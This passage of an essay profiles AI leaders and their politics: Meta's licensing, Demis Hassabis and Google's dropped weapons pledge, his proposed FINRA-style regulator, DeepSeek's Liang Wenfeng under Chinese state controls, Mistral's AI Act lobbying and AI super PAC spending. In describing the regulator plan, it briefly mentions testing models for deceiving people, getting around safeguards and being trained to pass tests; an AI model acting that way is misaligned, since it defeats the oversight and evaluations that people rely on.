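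Meta has not fully followed the stronger version of its argument. According to Kitson, Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, yet Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open also covers the model's output, so Lambert thinks developers can't be sure they may train other models on that output. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had told Washington that America could not lead if it restricted that kind of learning. Chinese companies can ignore Meta's terms with less risk than American start-ups can.

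## Demis Hassabis: international rules and the end of Google's weapons pledge

Unlike Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis has worked for someone else since January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory he had founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He has tried to limit what any one company or country could do with AI, first through the terms of the sale and later by proposing international institutions. Google has since dropped most of the limits it accepted, and Hassabis publicly defended the most controversial of those changes.

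### What DeepMind asked for in 2014

Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind. The founders also wanted a promise that nobody would use the company's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and an ethics board to oversee its use. Hassabis confirmed both conditions to the journalist Steven Levy a year later. According to Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a history of the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, Facebook had offered more money but would not accept the board. If that is right, the founders gave up money for their conditions when few politicians or customers cared about advanced AI, which is good evidence of conviction.

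The conditions did not last. Google never named the board's members, and in Olson's account the board met only once, in 2015, with Musk as host. By the end of that year Musk was funding OpenAI. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended those talks in 2021 and that a council of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

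Musk alleged that Hassabis wanted sole control of AI, and the "AGI dictatorship" emails of 2017 show that two of OpenAI's other founders shared his fear. No public document shows that Hassabis had such a plan. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* described an agreement with Google that would have put any AGI DeepMind built under an ethics board. The board's members were secret, so it would hardly have been democratic, and independence from Google would have given Hassabis more power as well as more room for caution. But the accusation came from people who were building a competitor. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes Musk's early worry as being about Google, and reports that he now calls Hassabis's ideas on regulation "a thoughtful framework overall".

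### Project Maven and the pledge of 2018

Google's best-known promise about weapons came from a staff protest and had little to do with DeepMind's contract. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. After journalists revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping, more than 3,000 employees told its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that the company should not be "in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let its Maven contract expire, and a week later Pichai published the company's AI Principles.

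The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But Pichai said that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge covered more of Google than the 2014 condition did, but it prohibited much less military work.

That July DeepMind's three founders also signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. They signed as individuals, so Google could not revise the commitment.

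The 2014 condition became harder to apply as DeepMind's research went into ordinary Google products. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, which builds Gemini. Google's cloud business sells Gemini to governments as well as companies, so an army could end up using DeepMind's work even if DeepMind built nothing for it. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Time, which obtained the letter, linked it to Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

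### The revision of February 2025

Google removed its list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the deleted wording with the new commitment to "responsible development and deployment", which appears in full in Google's *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people | No specific commitment |
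| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific commitment |
| Overall harm | Google will not pursue technologies likely to cause it | Likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue AI whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should keep the work in line with those principles |

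Under the old principles, an employee could object to a project by pointing to the list of things Google had promised not to do. Now the employee would have to argue that Google's oversight was inadequate, and Google would judge the argument. The references to international law don't replace the ban on weapons, because most weapons are legal.

Hassabis defended the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post he signed with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments with those values to work together on AI that would, among other things, support national security. Kollewe (2025), in *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons*, reports that Hassabis said Google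 was overhauling the guidelines because the world was changing.

Their argument reasonably supports helping democratic armies, but it is a poor reason to delete the promise on surveillance. Democracies that respect human rights should have little need for surveillance that violates accepted norms, so Google could have kept that promise and still helped them. Amodei holds a similar view of democracies, and a year later he risked his company to keep two restrictions on the American military's use of Claude.

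The post appeared two weeks after Trump's inauguration, and OpenAI and Meta had already opened their models to military customers. Commercial strategy and adaptation to these changes therefore explain Google's timing at least as well as a new belief about geopolitics. Hassabis may have argued against the change in private, but he signed the public argument for it, so that argument is the best available evidence of his position.

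Many of his staff disagreed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to unionise, partly because of the revision. Google kept taking defence work, winning one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, and that December Gemini became the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that some employees said publicly that they had resigned over a further Pentagon deal in April 2026. None of this shows that Google has built an autonomous weapon, so Hassabis may well have kept his personal pledge of 2018. But the promise he obtained in 2014 no longer holds, because the armed forces now use his laboratory's main product.

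### From CERN to Wall Street's regulator

Hassabis called for international rules on AI while Google was loosening its own. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research so that countries can agree on the facts. He said an international centre for AI safety research could come later, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund. Eventually, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might audit AI projects.

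In February 2025, the same month Google ended its weapons pledge, Hassabis went further and suggested a CERN for AGI. Scientists from many countries would work together on the final steps, an inspectorate would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a kind of technical United Nations would decide how to use the results. If carried out, the plan would have moved the industry's most valuable research out of Google and every other company.

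The plan Hassabis published on 14 July 2026 is much more modest. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by stockbroking firms, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, which would have to cover hiring leading researchers and buying computing power for large tests.

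The body would choose benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "frontier-class". Any company with such a model would count as a frontier lab, and weaker models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. Labs would share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests.

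Hassabis expects the body to design its early tests with the labs, then later write its own and keep those secret so that companies can't train models to pass them. It would update the tests about every quarter. Sharing models would be voluntary until the tests had proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

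The plan's least developed part is the step from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis says this step "could quickly follow", but he does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough or what law would let the body keep a model off the market. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulating body of this kind, and it regulates financial markets. Congress would probably have to act before anyone could enforce a ban on an unsafe model, as it would under Amodei's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identifies the step to compulsory testing as the main difference between the two plans, because Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens.

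Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily, but wanted a precise route to compulsory rules and independent audits. Without a date or a defined measure of success, the companies could keep calling the tests immature for as long as they disliked the results.

### Can companies pay for their own referee?

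Critics can point to FINRA's own record. FINRA has the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting showing that it labelled no firms in the first year, although the consultants thought at least 13 deserved it. An AI regulator would depend on far fewer companies for its funding, and many of the experts it needed would have worked for those companies or hope to. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board's members should be independent, which would help. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he imagines the independent members including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

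The best argument for keeping the body somewhat apart from government is that independence might better protect it from political interference. The Commerce Department already had a centre for testing AI models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had agreed in May to let the department test the company's models. But Kahn notes that the administration had replaced its first choice to run the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

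Hassabis called the June order against Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call" and thought Washington needed settled procedures instead of improvised directives. He also had a practical reason to want them, because a similar order against Gemini would have denied him, as a non-American, access to his own laboratory's model.

The plan also suited Google commercially. In July 2026 its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and a coordinated slowdown does the least harm to a company that is behind. Hassabis had been asking for outside oversight since 2014, when DeepMind had no product to protect, so Google's troubles can't be why he wants it, though they may be why Google was comfortable with him campaigning for it.

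### An American route to international rules

Hassabis wrote that the United States was "well positioned" to go first because of its economic and technical strength. He hoped that other countries would then agree on how to manage the worst risks and that everyone would have access to the benefits. This gave Washington a large role, although Hassabis, who is British, had recently wanted many countries to govern AGI together.

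It may simply have been realistic. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival labs and European officials, and told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year. No treaty organisation could have started so quickly. Kahn calls the idea "politically astute", since the administration had repeatedly rejected licensing but might accept a body that was voluntary at first and cost taxpayers little. Hassabis seems to have still wanted outside oversight, as he had under Biden, but changed his approach to suit the government in power.

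The change of means still matters, because other countries would have shared control of a CERN for AGI, whereas a US standards body could give them rules they had no part in writing. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed an American body. Chinese companies that wanted American customers would have to follow its rules, and other governments might rely on its tests, as many rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But Kahn points out that a government building a model for its own army doesn't need permission to sell it in America. The inspectorate in Hassabis's earlier proposals was meant to detect such projects.

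The industry welcomed the plan. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and even Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, thought it better than direct government regulation. Within three days, news broke that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it went no further.

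The accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September was weaker, because it included the voluntary part of Hassabis's idea but not his route to compulsory testing. It provides for independent audits, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

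### Who decides at Google

By then Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. On 5 August, three weeks after publishing his plan and seven weeks after sitting beside Trump at Évian, he became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

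The evidence suggests that Google did not remove Hassabis for wanting to slow down AI development. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from running a technology business. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what was coming. Google also had commercial reasons to welcome the change. Its models were about six months behind the best at coding, and one executive told Albergotti that people at Google expected AI development to speed up.

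The new job may let Hassabis advocate more freely for international rules. He no longer has to release an overdue model while telling governments that the industry is moving too fast, and he can spend more time persuading officials outside the United States. But he still works for Alphabet, where Pichai runs the business and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control most of the votes. Google has let Hassabis campaign for such rules for years, and none of his proposals has yet made it lose a contract or call off a product launch. When the limits he wanted conflicted with what the company wanted, as they did over the ethics board, DeepMind's independence and military customers, the company got its way.

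In July, Hassabis wrote that the world needed time and space to get the next step right. Any decision to hold back Gemini now rests with Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. In the August memos, Kavukcuoglu promised staff "velocity" and Pichai told them, "We have to accelerate all this work". Pichai was Google's executive at the September meeting with Trump, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

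## Liang Wenfeng and Arthur Mensch: national independence outside the United States

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Arthur Mensch of Mistral run AI companies in countries that can't count on American technology. The US government restricts which chips Liang can buy. Mensch's European customers can usually buy any American model, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed them how quickly they could lose access to one. Both men argue that their part of the world needs its own AI. Liang speaks mostly as a researcher who wants China to do original work, and Mensch mostly as a supplier.

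### Two interviews with Liang

Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a machine-learning hedge fund he had also founded. Before 2025 he gave only two interviews about it, both to Lily Yu (于丽丽) of Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. They are the best evidence of his views because he gave them before China's leaders had taken any public interest in him.

The first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), hardly mentions China. Liang said he was going into AI out of curiosity and wanted to test conjectures, such as that human thought is essentially a process of language. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021, before the US government restricted their sale. He compared this to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. He doubted that anyone could find a commercial reason for basic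 research. He planned to publish most of DeepSeek's results to keep a few people and companies from monopolising the technology. He came closest to expressing national feeling when he said that China had plenty of suitable people, in answer to Yu's question about whether he would poach staff from OpenAI or Facebook.

By the second interview, in July 2024, China had become a main subject. DeepSeek had just released V2, a model that cost about one-seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and its low prices had started a price war in China. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation, Liang says V2 surprised Silicon Valley because Chinese companies were used to following. He says "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", not the year or two by which people often say Chinese AI trails. He says Chinese companies spent thirty years waiting for better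 hardware and software to arrive from elsewhere and making their money from applications, and that a richer China ought to contribute something.

Liang thought Chinese companies were held back by a lack of confidence and by not knowing how to organise talented people for research, rather than by a lack of capital. He estimated that China's best model designs and training methods needed about twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, and that less efficient use of data doubled the requirement again, to about four times as much.

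That estimate helps explain his complaint about American export controls. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. A company that needs four times the computing power suffers badly when it can't buy chips, and it has a strong reason to become more efficient, as DeepSeek did. The remark therefore supports both Amodei and Huang in their dispute over the controls.

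Liang gave several reasons for releasing models openly, and none was about China's influence abroad. He thought that keeping a disruptive technology secret protects a company only for a while, so DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that it earned respect and pleased researchers, who like to see others build on their work. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". When Yu pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both started open and then closed their models, Liang said DeepSeek would not do the same. DeepSeek has kept releasing its models openly so far, though by his own account this involves little sacrifice.

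### Pride in Chinese science

Orwell's distinction between patriotism and nationalism helps in interpreting Liang's remarks, which many readers have taken as a challenge to the United States. Liang said China had lived off progress that came from generations of work by Western-led technical communities, and he attributed Nvidia's lead to a whole Western community and industry. He wanted China to have a community like that. When he called OpenAI "not a god", he was talking about a competitor, and hardly about geopolitics. MR Online, a socialist website, went further than Liang did when it introduced its translation of the 2024 interview by announcing an "Eastern-led revolution".

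Liang wanted China to be good at science, which doesn't require another country to be bad at it. His hopes would have come true if Chinese and American laboratories had gone on learning from each other's papers indefinitely. Wang, by contrast, said in a Washington Post advertisement that America must win a war, which would require another country to lose.

We can't infer from the interviews what Liang would want if DeepSeek took the lead, because people who are behind often talk modestly about joining in. His feelings also don't limit how the Chinese state uses his models. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official gave little public evidence, but the Chinese army could use an openly released model without Liang's help.

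### What he told investors

In May 2026 Liang spoke to prospective investors for nearly four hours, and in July an apparent transcript spread across Chinese social media. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not confirm it was genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company then paused a new round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated at the coverage. He would have had less reason to be frustrated at coverage of a simple forgery, so the transcript is probably at least roughly right.

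The leaked minutes contain more national language than the interviews do. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes, quotes Liang using the phrase "historic mission" while discussing how China will overcome its dependence on foreign chips. Huawei had apparently allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its AI chips. Liang said that bigger Chinese companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware.

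Spending money on a domestic supplier for that reason is AI nationalism in Hogarth's sense, practised by a company instead of a government. It is also prudent, because DeepSeek will need Huawei if the US government manages to cut off the other supply, and the purchase presumably pleases officials in Beijing.

Liang expected a division of labour, according to ChinaTalk's summary, with the United States keeping its lead in capability for now and China pushing down the price of intelligence, as it has done with manufactured goods. He did not promise investors that China would beat America. In the selected questions and answers that The Low Down translated, he says Chinese companies may have a lasting advantage in cost and product design, but perhaps no broader one. He also thought China was wasting resources on far too many companies that build models, compared with about three in the United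 States, and he expected three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain.

ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Altman, Amodei and Musk all argue that someone worse would otherwise build AGI first, which assumes there is a rival to fear. Liang treats AGI as a fascinating problem, and his reasons for building it don't depend on such a rival, although he might be more careful with the technology if he worried about it more.

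### What the state asks of its founders

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang joined a symposium where Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the government's draft annual report. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report, describes him looking conspicuously young among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. A week later, CGTN (2025), part of China's state broadcaster, published a flattering profile of him. On 17 February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with private business leaders, where Xi urged the executives to "show their talent", according to Kyabram Free Press. News footage of the meeting was photographed playing on a giant screen at a Beijing shopping complex (The Korea Times, 2025).

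Neither meeting is good evidence of political ambition, since a Chinese founder can't easily turn down the premier or the president. Other Chinese technology executives have taken formal political roles. Lei Jun of the phone and car maker Xiaomi and Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, which builds language models, are deputies to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Members of both can submit proposals, which executives often use to seek help for their industries. But the Communist Party controls who gets a seat, and neither body can overrule it. A seat gives an executive access and protection, but much less independent power than Musk had as a donor who could threaten to unseat members of Congress.

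Early in 2025 Chinese officials also told AI leaders to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that the officials feared travellers would give away secrets and that the Americans might detain executives as bargaining chips. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Liang declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February, though he might have done so anyway, given how much he dislikes publicity.

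The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports around the same time. The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the government had demanded this. By May 2026, founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval to leave the country, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). China had long applied such rules to officials and managers of state companies, but not to private AI firms on this scale.

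New exit rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop people from leaving China if their departure might endanger the security of the country's industry or technology, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report. It repeats Bloomberg's account that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for a short holiday. The restrictions aren't a complete ban, and nobody has published the list of people affected. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) links the tightening to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, which Beijing forced Meta to undo.

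Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would never close its models, but keeping that promise now depends partly on the government's permission. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but the controls would cover handing over the technology itself. Within days, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing.

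Liang also needs the state's tolerance more than its money. He told investors, "the government won't give me a single cent", apparently to assure them that DeepSeek had to survive as a business. Yet Fan and Li list a national AI investment fund, one of Beijing's main ways of financing the industry, among the backers of the first round. This need not contradict Liang, because an investment is not a subsidy. He put up 40% of that round himself, according to The Low Down, which works out at nearly $3 billion. *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that affiliates of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, had joined the backers by November. Beijing has little need for a large stake in DeepSeek because it can already decide whether Liang is allowed to travel.

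### When patriotic words are cheap

A statement is evidence of a belief to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if they didn't hold the belief. In China, an executive who loves the Communist Party and one who privately detests it would both praise national self-reliance in public, so an outsider can infer very little from such praise about whether an executive supports the Party.

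Chinese founders know they can be punished for criticising the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within about ten days they had stopped the share sale of Ant, his payments company, which would have been the largest in history, and he was not seen in public for around three months. American executives face pressure too, but Amodei could criticise the government in public, and Anthropic could sue it and win one of two cases.

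Liang's statements are more informative when they don't suit the official story. He told investors that DeepSeek could get chips in breach of American rules, and Chinese media reported him saying that China still relied on Nvidia and lagged behind America. He presumably didn't expect the public to hear any of this. Officials don't seem to have treated the remarks as forbidden, since The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* attributes its account of the meeting to Yicai, a state-owned outlet. Still, he wouldn't have made these remarks if he were only trying to flatter Beijing.

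Other Chinese AI leaders were just as blunt in public at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argued that the gap with the United States might be widening. According to Stellar Moments, a summary of a podcast about the event, he said Chinese companies do well on benchmarks for open models, which helps "make ourselves feel good", while the best American models are closed and remain ahead. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, so he had little commercial reason to be modest. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He complained that serving customers used most of Alibaba's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

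ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of the discussion, also covers why Chinese companies draw inspiration from Palantir, the American military contractor, in selling AI to businesses. This suggests that the speakers do not see the United States only as an enemy. Executives who say they are short of chips may hope that Beijing will give them more, or that Washington will relax its restrictions. But Tang and Lin could have made that request without doubting their own companies' benchmark results or odds of success, so their pessimism was probably mostly sincere.

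### Mensch and the sale of independence

Mensch is free to say what he likes about his government, but patriotism and salesmanship are unusually hard to separate in his case. He worked at DeepMind in Paris before founding Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. In a 2025 podcast with Huang, he compared AI to electricity a century ago, when a country that built no power plants was setting itself up to buy power from its neighbours and depend on them. He also argues that models carry cultural assumptions, and that governments and companies should be able to run AI on their own machines and adapt it themselves.

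European politicians use "technological sovereignty" to mean having enough control over a service that no foreign government or company can take it away. Mistral's open-weight models provide much of this control, since neither the US nor the French government can take back a downloaded copy.

Mistral is less independent than its sales pitch suggests. American venture capital firms led its first two big funding rounds, and the data centre business it announced in June 2025 was to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion that September and became the largest shareholder, so European owners now have more influence. But when Mistral has had to choose between growing quickly and avoiding American suppliers, it has chosen to grow. That was probably right for the company, because no European firm sells a comparable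 chip. Mensch therefore offers independence from American models and cloud companies, but not from American technology as a whole.

France has helped Mistral in several of the ways Hogarth predicted. Its public investment bank bought shares in the company. In February 2025 Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In December 2025 the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that lets the services and related public research bodies use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral had agreed earlier that year to develop military AI with Helsing, a German defence company.

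Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic came weeks after the French agreement became public. A French general watching it might conclude that suppliers shouldn't have vetoes, or that a foreign supplier is a risk whatever its contract says, and either conclusion benefits Mistral. Mistral's military work is weak evidence of Mensch's conviction, because working for a national army is less controversial in France than it was at Google and he seems to have lost nothing by it.

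### The fight over the AI Act

Mistral was a few months old when it became one of the most influential companies in the debate over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had designed the Act to regulate AI by its use, with strict rules for risky uses such as medical devices or hiring. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which others use to build their products.

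Mensch objected, arguing in November 2023 that the Act should remain a law about product safety. He saw a model as more like a programming language, and thought the company that turned it into a product should be responsible for the result. He also thought extra rules for models would favour large companies that could afford to comply. The argument has some merit for a start-up, but his approach puts the burden on thousands of smaller businesses that can't see how the model was trained. A hospital supplier, for example, would struggle to find out whether another company's model will help someone make a weapon.

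Cédric O had the political connections, having been France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. He became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder at its founding. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the draft Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. That autumn he said the law could kill Mistral. From September he and Mensch sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

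The French press reported that O had paid about €176 for shares worth some €23 million by December. France's ethics authority had told him not to lobby his former government colleagues for three years, and he denied having a conflict of interest. Thierry Breton, the French EU commissioner who oversaw the Act, said publicly that Mistral was defending its own interests rather than the general interest. O may well have believed that Europe needed a company like Mistral, but a former minister who holds shares in the national champion should not be advising the government on how to treat its industry.

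On 19 November France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Germany had its own AI start-up, Aleph Alpha, to consider. It is hard to say how much Mistral influenced the French position, because Macron already worried that Europe regulated technologies it didn't produce, but Mistral gave him a French company to cite.

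The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal requires all makers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and gives makers of the most powerful models further safety duties. The law presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is more than Mistral was known to have used for any model. Makers of open models are exempt from some of the lighter duties.

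Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began selling Mistral's new flagship model through its cloud. Mistral kept the model's weights closed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, said the story about European champions seemed to have been a front for American lobbying. Her claim goes too far, because the investment was tiny next to Mistral's value of about €2 billion and gave Microsoft no control. But lawmakers had weakened their demands partly for the sake of an open European alternative, so the closed model and the Microsoft deal gave them good reason to feel foolish.

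Mensch has since accepted the rules for models more readily than his warnings suggested. In early July 2025 he and the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the main parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused. A week later Mistral said it would sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta rejected. Signing was easier for Mistral than it would have been in 2023, when it had far fewer staff and the text of the rules was not settled. It may also reassure the banks and ministries that buy from Mistral because they want a European supplier under European law.

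By the start of 2026 the argument had shifted mostly to the Act's rules on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months and simplifying some duties, which would grant much of what the executives' letter requested. Delay helps Mistral's customers more directly than Mistral, because the customers put models into hiring systems and medical products. It also helps American companies that sell to the same customers. Mensch has lobbied on these rules like any other software supplier, and the argument about national independence adds little here.

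### Catching up and selling distrust

Liang and Mensch want different things from the United States. Liang would benefit if Washington let him buy more chips and Chinese and American researchers kept sharing their work, while Mensch benefits when Europeans trust Washington less. Axios reports that Amodei told the G7 leaders at Évian to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI. Mensch was in the room, along with the heads of AI laboratories from Japan, Germany, Italy and Britain, and such companies need some splintering to stay in business.

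Their interests also affect how they describe the race. At Davos in January 2026, Mensch called it a "fairy tale" that China was behind the West in AI, within two weeks of Tang Jie's warning in Beijing that the gap might be growing. Both views were defensible, because open Chinese models were very good but closed American ones were better. Mensch's view also suits Mistral, because if the American lead is an illusion, European customers give up little by buying from his company.

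Amodei's nationalism, like Wang's in 2025, depends heavily on the idea that the winner of the AI race could dominate everyone else. That belief makes the race urgent for Amodei, and neither Liang nor Mensch shares it. Mensch told the New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, and compared talk about it to the creation of a god. If no AI will let one country dominate the rest, a country can be second or third in AI and still live comfortably, provided nobody else can switch off its systems. Liang does believe in AGI and expects it in his lifetime, but he talks about it as something to discover.

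Liang has more personal control over his company than Mensch, who answers to outside investors with large stakes. Liang has used that control to protect his research and his privacy, and there is no sign that he seeks power outside DeepSeek. His wish to be left alone may be the most political thing about him, because Beijing has made it hard to fulfil. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that in September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

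## AI money in the 2026 US elections

American AI executives can try to choose their lawmakers by funding campaigns, whereas Liang has no say in who governs China. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Musk alone gave about six times as much, but he said he was worried about immigration and control of the Senate. The $79 million is better evidence of what AI companies want from government, because most of it came from two networks created to fight over AI laws.

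### Whether states may regulate AI

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so states such as California and New York have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again in December and failed, and Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia kept criticizing AI money and won his state senate race in June.

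Leading the Future, the larger of the two networks, started in August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate vote. It wants federal law to preempt state AI laws. Its backers make the usual argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China (summarised in Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

That reasoning combines two claims that support different policies. The first is that companies must follow fifty laws, a problem that a single strict federal law would solve. The second is that rules slow American companies down, in which case only a weak federal law would help, and the number of states with their own laws would matter little. Leading the Future supported preemption before Congress had agreed on any guardrails, and it spent more than $8 million against a Democrat who had written some. It nonetheless says it wants "strong and smart guardrails"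 and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

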